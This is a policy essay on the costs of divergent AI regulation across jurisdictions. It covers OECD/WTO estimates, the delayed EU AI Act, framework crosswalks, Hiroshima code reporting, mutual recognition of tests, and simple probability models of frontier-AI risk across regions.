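The model measures how restrictive AI rules are and hardly captures how much they differ, so its percentages do not estimate the cost of divergence. Its index of trade restrictions gives the same score to economies that leave safeguards largely to the exporter and economies that require approved safeguards in advance. In the best scenario, both systems coexist at no extra cost. The 1.77% gain therefore comes from every economy having moderate rules, whether or not those rules match. If anything, this supports the optimistic view of regional adaptation,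 but the model cannot show that differences cost little, because it leaves that cost out.

AI duties also work differently from data restrictions. A ban on data transfers can stop a service at the border, while a testing duty makes entering the market more expensive. The model describes the economy of 2017, before companies sold generative AI.

The survey evidence is also limited. According to the notes the OECD published with the study, larger firms supplied 75% of the responses, and 25 of the 85 firms were in Japan. About a third of respondents could not say what the rules cost them.

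One survey answer comes closest to estimating the cost of duties that a firm cannot meet. Some 8% of respondents, or about seven firms, said that a requirement to store data locally combined with a ban on sending it abroad would keep them out of some markets. The economists assumed a cost increase of 500% for these firms. The average increase in data management costs under such rules was around 55%, and most of it seems to come from that assumption, since 8% of 500% is 40 percentage points. Anyone estimating the cost of conflicting AI duties will have the same difficulty, because a company that leaves a market has no compliance costs there to report.

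### Moving away and losing comparisons

The claim that companies move AI work to lax jurisdictions rests mostly on argument rather than data. Fritz and Giardini expect some firms to pull out of whole markets instead, which would deprive local people and businesses of their products. Apple released its AI features to European iPhone users about five months after American users and blamed the delay on an EU competition law, so the case is little evidence of the effects of AI rules.

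Companies often gain nothing by moving, because many AI laws apply wherever the affected people are. Faveri and colleagues point out that Colorado's law protects Colorado residents wherever the company is based. A firm that moves to Texas still has to comply or stop selling to Coloradans. Relocation is a more serious concern for harms that cross borders without a sale.

The OECD/WTO model suggests that lower-middle-income economies might gain about 0.2% of GDP when rival blocs restrict data, largely because many belong to neither bloc. The gain comes from rerouted trade, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of companies moving to avoid strict rules.

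Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of lost learning either, but Faveri and colleagues recount a good example from chemicals regulation. In 2011 the European Commission recommended that regulators call a material a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in some dimension. Although laboratories shared this definition, they used different techniques to count the particles and classified identical materials differently. A research project called NanoDefine then had to develop common methods.

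A hypothetical example shows how much harder faults can be to detect when regulators' records aren't comparable. Suppose a fault affects one in 2,000 decisions, and a regulator investigates after seeing it twice. Five regulators each review 600 decisions. The chance that at least one of them sees the fault twice is about 17%. If their records were comparable and they pooled all 3,000 decisions, the chance of seeing it twice would be about 44%.

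People harmed by the fault bear this loss. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients in poorer countries because developers trained them on data from rich ones. Divergent rules did not cause the misdiagnoses, and identical rules would not prevent them if nobody tested accuracy across skin tones. But a hospital in Nairobi could use a test done in London if both places reported accuracy for the same groups of patients.

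### Who pays

Small firms probably pay more relative to their size. In the OECD/WTO survey, firms said that about half the cost of complying with data transfer rules was fixed. Suppose a company with €10 million in sales spends €100,000 a year, or 1% of sales, on complying with a rulebook, and half of that cost is fixed. If the other half rises in proportion to sales, a company with €1 million in sales would pay €55,000, or 5.5%, and one with €1 billion would pay about 0.5%.

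Published accounts agree with this but add few measurements. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) compares a three-person team with a thousand-person company that has the same baseline duties. Faveri and colleagues note that mobile phone networks once used two incompatible standards, and that big companies such as Nokia and Qualcomm thrived while small handset makers could not afford to support both. That example involves technical standards rather than regulations, and Nokia and Qualcomm had other advantages.

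Some small firms avoid the cost of foreign rules by selling only at home, but they lose potential customers abroad. Compliance surveys miss this loss. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the amended AI Act reduces registration and documentation for companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue.

It is plausible that public bodies also face high costs, but the evidence is much weaker. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it warned that delays in standards and in setting up national authorities could raise costs for businesses and public authorities, but it did not estimate the public share. A small regulator has fixed costs like a small firm, since it needs someone who can test a model whether it supervises five companies or 500. Public bodies also benefit less from the Act's transitional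 rules. A high-risk system already on the market can stay outside the Act until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change.

Many of these estimates and arguments come from people with an interest in lighter rules. Google's charitable arm paid for the CEIMIA study. Two of its four writers previously worked for Google and Microsoft, and a third works for a company that sells AI assessments and insurance, though the study declares no conflicts of interest. Google's funding is a little odd, because the study argues that fragmentation helps giant companies. Perhaps large companies dislike the expense even when it hurts their rivals more. Companies know their own costs best, so lobbyists' figures can be useful when they include the method and cover divergence rather than regulation in general.

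### The Brussels effect and the delayed AI Act

Divergence would cost less if companies applied one strict market's rules everywhere. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford called this pattern the Brussels effect. It requires a market too big to abandon, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide.

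AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a large model twice is expensive, so a duty that affects training may well shape the product everywhere, but a company can switch labels, human review and registration on or off by country. The EU will therefore probably influence how companies build and document models more than how a bank in Brazil uses them.

The high-risk part of the Act has had little chance to influence anyone yet. Its main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. These dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready. By contrast,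 the Act's first bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. The new ban on sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026 (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

Observers disagree about whether this was a retreat. EU lawmakers blamed late standards and late national authorities, and The Decoder quotes a lawyer who thought the old deadline practically impossible. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions lobbying by American and European technology companies and concerns from Washington, but quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen denying that the EU was backing down. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only buy time.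 Researchers at the Jacques Delors Centre objected in the spring that the wider package made substantive changes without a proper assessment of their impact.

The Brussels effect is weaker under either interpretation. In 2025, a company that wanted to build one worldwide hiring system to the EU's specification had no finished standard to follow. South Korea's AI law, which also singles out high-impact uses, took effect in January 2026, so Korean officials will have nearly two years of experience before the EU's hiring rules apply. The amendment has also softened at least one duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. A company that had used the original EU wording as its global minimum would now be stricter than the EU requires.

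*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends that the EU work out a common approach with middle powers such as Japan and Canada. This is a more modest goal than setting the world's rules alone. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project. The Brussels effect remains plausible for general-purpose models, where the duties apply and the Commission can impose fines. It is too early to count on the effect to reduce the costs of divergence for high-risk uses.

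### Divergence as experiment

Uniform rules also have a drawback, because if a rule is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake at once. The American judge Louis Brandeis argued in 1932 that a single state could try out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. CERRE's paper makes the related argument that strong regulators and a few powerful companies in the EU concentrate decisions and so raise the risk of error. It recommends leaving more room for diversity. The paper is about power within one jurisdiction, but its reasoning extends fairly naturally to several.

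New York City's law on hiring software shows what such an experiment can teach. Since 2023, employers who use automated tools to screen candidates have had to publish the results of an independent bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Legislators elsewhere can learn from this not to leave that decision to employers. If every jurisdiction had copied New York's wording in 2023, all of them would have had the same loophole.

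Regulators can learn from one another in this way only if they can see and compare outcomes. With common measurements, their different rules amount to an experiment, but without them, each regulator has to guess why its figures are unusual. Lost learning may be the most important of the four costs because it also removes the main benefit of divergence. Regions could avoid much of this loss by agreeing on how to count incidents and report test results.

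Harmonisation could also produce weak rules. Faveri and colleagues describe how industry representatives in the United States have lobbied Congress to override state AI laws, although there was no federal standard to replace them. Overriding these laws would remove the differences between states, but also much of the protection. The OECD/WTO simulations suggest that removing rules can harm the economy too. If every economy dropped its rules on data flows, world GDP would fall by 0.91%, almost as much as if rival blocs restricted data flows to each other. Trade would become cheaper, but customers would trust foreign sellers less and buy less from them.

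This result depends on the assumption that safeguards increase demand. The size of that increase is based on firms' answers, and only about 55% of the firms thought safeguards could raise their sales. The result also differs between countries. Low-income and lower-middle-income economies would gain just under 0.5% of GDP from having no rules, but 4% to 5% if every economy adopted moderate safeguards. So a poorer country choosing between rival blocs and no rules has reason to ask for shared moderate safeguards instead.

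## Mapping and aligning frameworks: the OECD and G7 method

Regions can keep different AI rules and still use each other's findings, provided their officials first agree on what "AI system" means and describe risk management in the same steps. They can then match their texts clause by clause, collect company reports in a common format and, eventually, accept each other's tests. The OECD, the G7 and their partners have made good progress on the early stages, where governments give up little by agreeing. They have barely started on accepting each other's tests, which would probably save companies the most money.

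### A shared definition of an AI system

If one regulator counts software as AI and another does not, their incident figures cannot be compared. The OECD therefore began with a definition. *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* (Caira, 2023) quotes the 2019 version, which covered machine-based systems that influence their environment by producing recommendations, predictions or decisions. The 2023 revision added content to the list of outputs and allowed for implicit objectives. Both changes suit chatbots, which write text without an explicit goal for each answer. The revision also made inference the distinguishing feature of an AI system, which now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

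The definition has spread beyond the EU and the Council of Europe. The OECD reports in its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (2026) that the ASEAN guide and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) also adopt it, refer to it or depart from it only slightly.

Small differences in wording can still matter. NIST's framework predates the revision and follows the older wording, which doesn't include inference. The AI Act includes inference, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Software that refuses loans using a formula written by a bank's staff could therefore count as an AI system under NIST's framework but not under the AI Act.

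The frameworks agree less on the meaning of "risk". The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. NIST follows the international standard ISO 31000 and counts good consequences as well as bad ones. The OECD's guidance for companies covers only harm to people, society and the environment, but includes harm that a company is linked to through its suppliers and customers. An American firm that weighs a hiring tool's benefits along with its harms could sincerely report a lower risk than a European assessor would.

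### Shared steps of risk management

The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* divides risk management into four steps. A company that sells hiring software would first define the scope: who uses the tool, whom it affects and which principles apply. It would then assess the risks, for example by measuring how often the tool wrongly rejects older applicants, and treat them by retraining or withdrawing the tool. Governing runs alongside the other steps and includes monitoring, keeping records, consulting the people affected and making somebody responsible.

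NIST uses the names Map, Measure, Manage and Govern for a similar set of activities. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, from 2023, compares several such frameworks and concludes that all of them follow a similar and "sometimes functionally equivalent" process. Caira's presentation from July of that year places most of the differences in the Govern step. This is unsurprising, since local law often determines parts of a company's AI governance, such as what it must publish and whom it must consult.

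"Functionally equivalent" here describes the process, not the result. Two companies can follow the same four steps, and one can still release a tool that the other would have scrapped. Steps with the same heading also differ in content. NIST's options for treating a risk include transferring or accepting it, while under the OECD's guidance, companies should stop, prevent or reduce harm and help to put right any harm they have caused. If the hiring company buys insurance against lawsuits from rejected applicants, for example, it transfers the risk without making the applicants any better off.

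The OECD turned this work into practical advice in its Due Diligence Guidance, released at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. For each step in the guidance, the OECD lists related provisions in 18 other laws, codes and standards. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), from the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for companies, mentions plans for an online tool to compare national frameworks with the guidance.

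### Crosswalks with Singapore and Japan

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another and should mark the gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk's purpose as showing users how adopting one framework can help them meet the other's criteria. A company that has documented its work under the NIST framework can look up which parts of the Singaporean framework that work covers.

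In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a mapping between NIST's framework and AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework that IMDA developed. The table in NIST (2023) lists the matching AI Verify items by number for each of NIST's 19 categories. Every category has a match, and there is no column for gaps or explanations. The category on evaluating AI systems points to items under 11 of AI Verify's 12 headings, which barely narrows what a compliance officer has to read. The category on workforce diversity points to items on robustness and reproducibility, leaving the reader to work out the connection.

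NIST's *Crosswalk 2* (September 2024), which compares the US framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business on 39 topics, is more useful because it has a column for similarities and differences. For 33 topics, including risk assessment, it records "No differences noted", which a footnote defines as no major conceptual differences, though smaller ones may exist. The other six entries are more informative. On shutting down an old system, for example, NIST emphasises doing it safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what to tell stakeholders afterwards. A company could easily do both. Japanese officials chose which of their own sections address each topic, so the table partly reflects how Japan reads its own guidelines.

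Crosswalks need regular updating. NIST's public list, *Crosswalk Documents*, also includes a Korean table from December 2024 and a second Singaporean one from May 2025 (NIST, 2025), which covers NIST's additional guidance for generative AI. The only entry about the EU's AI Act dates from January 2023 and compares NIST's framework with the draft Act, which lawmakers later changed considerably.

Governments have sometimes overstated what these tables show. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a press release from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), said the two countries had "achieved" interoperability by completing the crosswalk. IMDA (2023) called the frameworks "aligned". But NIST warns on its list that a crosswalk does not imply that either text fully covers the other. The two countries also had not agreed to accept each other's test results.

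The most serious mistake is to assume that matching frameworks give people equal protection. The table for the US and Japan shows no differences on contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a system's decisions. But both frameworks are voluntary, so a woman whose loan application is rejected by software cannot use either one to force the bank to reconsider. Her chances in Tokyo or Chicago depend on other laws that are not in the table.

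### One duty, text by text

Building a small crosswalk shows how much judgement marking each text involves. The crosswalk here compares texts on one duty from the first action of the Hiroshima code, which in its simplest form requires developers to assess a system's risks before releasing it. A text is marked "full" if it covers both the assessment and the timing, "partial" if it covers only some of this, and "missing" if it places no such duty on developers. Legal force has its own column because a voluntary text can still be a full match. Most of the references come from the OECD's guidance and NIST's crosswalks.

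| Text and provision | What it covers | Match | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9(2) and 9(8) | Providers of high-risk systems evaluate foreseeable risks and test before putting the system on the market | Full | Binding, but not until December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them and assess systemic risks | Partial: the article sets no time, though the preamble mentions the period before release | Binding |
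| NIST framework, Map 5, Measure 2 and Manage 1 | Organisations describe impacts, evaluate the system and act on the results | Partial: the category texts do not mention release | Voluntary |
| Japan's guidelines, Part 2.D.I | Developers of advanced AI assess and reduce risks before and during deployment | Full | Voluntary |
| Singapore's AI Verify, Safety 4.1.1 to 4.3.1 | Companies check how they handle safety risks | Partial, provisionally: the official tables list item numbers without the timing | Voluntary |
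| Korea's AI Basic Act, Articles 32, 33 and 35 | Operators of the largest systems assess risks throughout the life cycle; others should try to assess effects on rights before offering high-impact AI | Partial: the firm duty has no fixed moment, and the duty with a fixed moment is only to try | Binding |
| ASEAN guide, Sections C.2 and C.3 | Organisations assess risk to decide how closely people should supervise a system | Partial: the purpose is different | Voluntary |
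| African Union's strategy | A plan for governments | Missing | None for developers |

Some of these marks depend on how much detail the assessor considers, as do the counts of shared requirements. NIST divides each category into subcategories, and under one of them, Manage 1.1, an organisation decides whether deployment should proceed. An assessor who includes the subcategories would give NIST a full match.

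The marks also depend on how much of the original duty the assessor writes down. Under the Hiroshima code, testing should include independent outside testers. If the assessor includes this in the duty, the EU's rules for high-risk systems fall to a partial match, because most providers of such systems may assess themselves. Japan keeps its full match because the relevant section of its guidelines adopts the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI. Japan's voluntary guidelines therefore score higher than the EU's rules, which are backed by fines. The column is a sound comparison of texts, but it would be badly misleading as a ranking of protection.

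### Anchors, hooks and too many foundations

Comparing every framework with every other one quickly becomes impractical. The 18 texts in the OECD's guidance would need 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 crosswalks, or 17 if everyone agreed to use one of the texts as the reference point.

The non-profit Partnership on AI and Microsoft propose a similar approach in Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*. An "anchor" is a text that others build on, and a "hook" is a text that builds on an anchor and connects it to another subject or level of detail. The paper also arranges texts in a "stack", from broad declarations at the top to technical standards at the bottom, and maps them by subject to show where there are many laws but few standards, or the reverse. According to the paper, rules can be coherent without becoming the same if they are well connected.

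The Hiroshima reporting framework can be an anchor for instruments on identifying and managing risks, and a hook when linked to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. For instance, a European regulator could accept parts of a company's Hiroshima report as evidence of what the company had disclosed.

Officials and experts discussed the proposal in April 2026 at a meeting organised by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* that some participants worried about "anchor inflation", in which too many foundational texts would make the idea useless. For the 18 frameworks above, a single anchor would need 17 crosswalks, while five anchors matched to one another and to each of the other 13 frameworks would need 75. Every organisation would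 like its own text to be an anchor, so inflation is likely unless somebody resists it. The participants thought the OECD's principles and definition came closest to being universal.

Even with a single anchor, two texts can both match it without matching each other. The OECD's table on identifying risks includes the ASEAN guide's section on human involvement and Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society. Both are relevant to the OECD's step, but a platform that followed the ASEAN section would not comply with Article 34 by doing so. The OECD warns that its table "is not an equivalency framework", a warning that deserves more prominence than it usually gets when people cite such tables.

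### The Hiroshima code and its reports

With common reporting, companies answer the same questions wherever they are based. The G7 chose this approach for its code on advanced AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has eleven actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks during development, before release and afterwards.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, and where appropriate incidents and misuse, after release.
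3. Publish what a system can and cannot do, and where people should not use it.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, including protection against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on reducing risks.
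9. Prioritise systems that address problems in areas such as climate, health and education.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 expected regional versions, since it wrote into the code that jurisdictions may implement the actions in their own ways. It also promised to develop tools for monitoring how companies apply them. The OECD drafted a questionnaire, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version, with 39 questions in seven sections, at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Organisations could answer at any length.

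Nineteen organisations reported in the first few months. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* found that companies with consumer products often published detailed documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses tended to share this information privately. Few had tools for verifying AI-generated content. The OECD eventually analysed 25 reports from the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. An outside count puts the total at 24 in late November 2025, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

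Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) describes a simpler format that separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each answers the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to report under it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Paris's public transport operator and a preparatory school. By 2 October, 31 organisations had published responses, according to a figure from Japan's communications ministry reported in a Japanese news article, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). At least 20 of the organisations that promised to report had therefore not yet published a report.

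Governments can show their support by joining the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which had 70 members (69 countries and the EU) on Japan's August 2026 list. This is often the most impressive figure in speeches, but it measures how many governments endorse the spirit of the process, not how many companies have disclosed anything.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 20 organisations | Tested the draft questionnaire |
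| Spring 2025 | 19 organisations | Published the first reports |
| First round as a whole | 25 reports | Analysed by the OECD |
| May 2026 | More than 50 organisations | Promised to report under version 2.0 |
| August 2026 | 70 Friends Group members | Supported the process politically |
| October 2026 | 31 organisations | Had published responses under version 2.0 |

The first 24 reports came from eight countries: nine from Japan, seven from the United States, and the rest from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. None came from Africa, Latin America, China, India or Southeast Asia, or from the G7 members Britain, France and Italy. French reports should follow, since many of the organisations that promised to use version 2.0 are French.

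For some regions, the absence had little to do with companies' willingness to take part. An organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that had adhered to the OECD's AI Principles. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings, 2026) lists 13 Friends Group countries that did not clearly qualify, including Kenya, Nigeria and seven ASEAN members, among them Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam. Nigeria's government could endorse the Hiroshima Process, but a Nigerian developer could not file a report. The changes that the OECD announced for version 2.0 concern the size and role of organisations and do not mention this rule.

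### What the first reports were worth

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed people who had designed or used the Hiroshima framework. Respondents were recruited through mailing lists and social media, so they probably know more about such frameworks than most people in the industry. Even so, about half had heard of it but didn't know it in detail.

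Companies said writing a report helped them internally because it made them work out who was responsible for what and where their policies had gaps. The reports were less useful for comparing companies. They ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten combined these with material on particular models, and one focused on a particular model. About a third relied heavily on links to other web pages, which companies can change or delete after submitting.

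Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies in effect answered yes. They often described testing programmes without giving error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The largest developers, which had the most resources to answer in detail, sometimes gave less specific answers than smaller firms and referred readers to their own documents.

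Nobody outside these companies routinely checks the reports, so readers cannot tell whether a developer actually runs the testing programme it describes. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who did the review and what they found. They also want a mix of fixed and open questions, more figures, and eligibility for organisations from all Friends Group countries. They suggest governments could take reports into account when buying AI systems, which would give companies a stronger reason to take part. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework had submitted a report.

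Some of these problems are hard to solve because companies have different incentives. Careful companies gain more from reporting if outsiders can see that they are better than their rivals, while careless ones would rather avoid the comparison. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring the reports, participants objected, so making reports comparable may lead some of them to leave the framework. The OECD has so far put wider participation first. The separate questions for each role in version 2.0 should make answers a bit easier to compare, but checking those answers would be a bigger change.

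Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon by the time it came out. These ties are not a strong reason to doubt the criticisms, which would be uncomfortable for those companies too. G7 ministers evidently still value the framework, since in October 2026 they included it among the existing work they could use for frontier AI.

### Accepting each other's tests

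A common report shows a foreign regulator what a company did, but the regulator may still order its own test. Under mutual recognition, the regulator would accept a test or certificate from abroad. In the invented example of the hiring software firm, mutual recognition saved €80,000 a year.

Traditional mutual recognition leaves each side's rules as they are. The EU has had such agreements with the United States, Japan and other countries for decades, covering goods such as telecommunications equipment. A laboratory in Japan can test a device against European rules, and European authorities accept the certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't need a European laboratory. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may also certify AI systems, but no such agreement on AI seems to exist yet.

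Participants in the April 2026 meeting said such agreements would need common terms, benchmarks and procedures for assessing compliance. Singapore has begun to address who does the testing. Its assurance sandbox, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, pairs companies with outside testers who look for particular problems, such as invented answers or discrimination in hiring. The scheme was popular enough that Singapore added an accreditation programme for testers. Accreditation gives foreign regulators a reason to trust tests by firms they don't know.

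Accepting a test from a country with different rules is harder, but it can work if the report includes the measurements as well as the result. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants. Region A requires the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's, and the tool passes, because 24/30 is exactly 80%. Region B allows a gap of no more than five percentage points, and the tool fails, because the gap is six. If the report gives both rates, region B can apply its own limit without ordering a new test, which it couldn't do with only a certificate of passing.

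Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly propose that every AI system carry a machine-readable file, which they compare to a nutrition label, with standard information on bias, energy use and data origin. Laws would set the limits, and technical standards would determine how companies report. Their precedent is the inventory of software components that the US government began to expect from its suppliers after a 2021 executive order. The practice spread through public purchasing rather than a treaty, and regions could use the same approach without waiting for one another.

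Their design has a gap on bias, though, because companies could choose which fairness measures to report, as long as at least one covers the whole system and one compares groups. If one company reported selection rates and another reported error rates, both would comply but nobody could compare their results. The standard would have to require the underlying counts, so that a regulator could calculate whichever measure it needs.

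Wasi and colleagues also point out that ISO 27001, a security standard that many companies use to help comply with EU data protection law, certifies how a company manages security, not how its products behave. The same is true of most AI management standards. A regulator that accepted a foreign management certificate in place of a test of the hiring tool would learn nothing about the people the tool rejects.

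### Interoperable technology, compatible law

One participant in the April 2026 meeting objected to using the word "interoperability" for laws. The participant argued that it fits the technical level, where systems exchange data, and the level of meaning, where both sides understand a term such as "incident" in the same way, but that organisations and laws need only be compatible. The OECD has used the word more broadly. One definition in Caira's presentation is the ability of different privacy regimes or legal frameworks to work together.

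This dispute is partly about words, but the words officials choose can affect what they do. If they treat law as a technical system, differences between laws look like faults to fix. Whether the police may use live facial recognition is a political choice, but a government could avoid debating it by claiming that international standards require a particular answer. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and defend a technical detail, such as a file format, as if it were a national value. Some participants also worried that harmonised laws would be weak.

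The division between technology and politics works well in the hiring example, where the two regions share the format and the selection rates and each keeps its own limit. It is harder to maintain when they have to decide what goes into the file. Participants disagreed about whether technical standards should include human rights requirements. Some thought standards are widely accepted because they stay out of politics, and others replied that standard-setters cannot ignore rights that governments have already agreed to protect.

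Laws can block technical alignment, as the hypothetical firm's conflict over ethnicity data shows. Region A requires the data and region B forbids it, so region B's tests could follow the common format and still leave the ethnicity field empty. Region A's regulator could not use those tests to check for ethnic bias until one region changed its law or both accepted another way of measuring bias.

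## Deciding which frontier-risk rules must match across regions

If two regions set different limits on bias in hiring software, most of the people harmed by the looser limit live in the region that set it and can press their own government to change it. The people harmed by loose rules on frontier AI would often live elsewhere and have no such influence. A criminal in one country could use a model built in a second to shut down hospitals in a third, whose government had no say in either country's rules.

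*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, argues that regions can coordinate on frontier risk without identical regulation, but that they need to watch for gaps that open when AI is developed, deployed and used across borders. Which gaps are dangerous depends on how the efforts of different regions combine.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

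A public good is something that people benefit from whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air. Economists used to assume that the amount available was simply the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If xᵢ is what region i contributes and X is what everyone gets, the main possibilities are:

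- Total effort, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions works roughly like this.
- Best shot, X = max(xᵢ). If one country can deflect an asteroid, everybody is safe.
- Weakest link, X = min(xᵢ). Smallpox remained a threat to every country until health workers had stopped it in the last one, Somalia, in 1977.

Suppose four regions contribute 8 each and a fifth contributes 2. Everyone gets 34 if the benefit depends on total effort, 8 if it depends on the best single effort, and 2 if it depends on the weakest link. If one of the four then raises its contribution to 10, the first two results rise to 36 and 10, but the weakest-link result stays at 2. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems in much the same way, but his *Why cooperate?* treats mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, as a separate problem.

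In a weakest-link problem, a region that does less than its neighbours lowers its own protection along with theirs, so it gains little by leaving the work to them. Hirshleifer therefore expected people to undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. He expected them to undersupply best-shot goods more, since everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found strong experimental support for both predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

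Frontier AI has this advantage only in part. A government that relaxes its rules may gain ground on its rivals, especially when they are holding back. Doubt about what others will do is also damaging. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to collectively contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold lay or what crossing it would do, even among those who would have preferred to cooperate. Governments that disagree about where AI becomes dangerous are in a similar position.

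Few real problems fit one type exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest link and best shot as the ends of a range. "Weaker-link" goods fall in between, where the lowest contributions do the most damage but others can partly make up for them.

### The chance of at least one disaster

Suppose region i has a probability pᵢ of causing, in a given year, a disaster that harms everyone. It avoids one with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the regions' chances are independent, we can multiply these figures to get the probability that all of them avoid one. The chance of at least one disaster is then

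1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

| Five regions (invented figures) | Calculation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1% | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |
| One at 10%, four at 1% | 1 − 0.90 × 0.99⁴ | 13.5% |
| One at 10%, four at zero | 1 − 0.90 | 10% |
| One at 5%, four at 1% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁴ | 8.7% |
| One at 10%, four at 0.5% | 1 − 0.90 × 0.995⁴ | 11.8% |

One careless region nearly triples the total risk, and the other four cannot bring it below 10% no matter how careful they become. Halving the careless region's risk lowers the total by almost five percentage points, while halving the risk in all four careful regions lowers it by less than two.

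This is a weaker-link problem, since the careful regions can still reduce the total risk a little. Removing one percentage point of risk has a similar effect in any region, lowering the total by 0.96 points in the careless region and 0.87 in a careful one. The careless region matters more because it has ten points to remove, and the first few are probably inexpensive to remove. Careful regions may therefore do better to pay for safety in the careless one than to perfect their own rules.

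The formula assumes independence, meaning that a disaster in one region makes one elsewhere neither more nor less likely. This could be wrong in either direction:

- If all five regions rely on the same flawed test, they may fail together. The chance of at least one disaster could then be as low as 1%, but five would come at once.
- If strict rules in four regions push risky projects into the fifth, cutting the four to zero raises the fifth above 10%, and the formula understates the danger.

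It also assumes that a disaster anywhere harms every region as much as one at home. If only a tenth of disasters spread abroad, a careful region faces a 1% risk from itself, 1% from the careless region (a tenth of 10%) and 0.1% from each of the other three. Its total risk is then about 2.3% instead of 13.5%, and pressing the careless region to change is much less urgent. An assessor should therefore ask how far a failure would spread before asking how careless each region is.

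Nobody knows the true probabilities for AI, so the formula is useful for deciding where to work first and useless for forecasting.

### Aim, threshold, method and timing

Two regions' rules can differ in aim, threshold, method and timing. If a rule covers models that could help someone make a biological weapon, its aim is to prevent that help, and its threshold is the amount of help that regulators consider too much. The method is how regulators check whether a model exceeds the threshold, for example by having biologists question it. The timing is when they have to check, such as before release.

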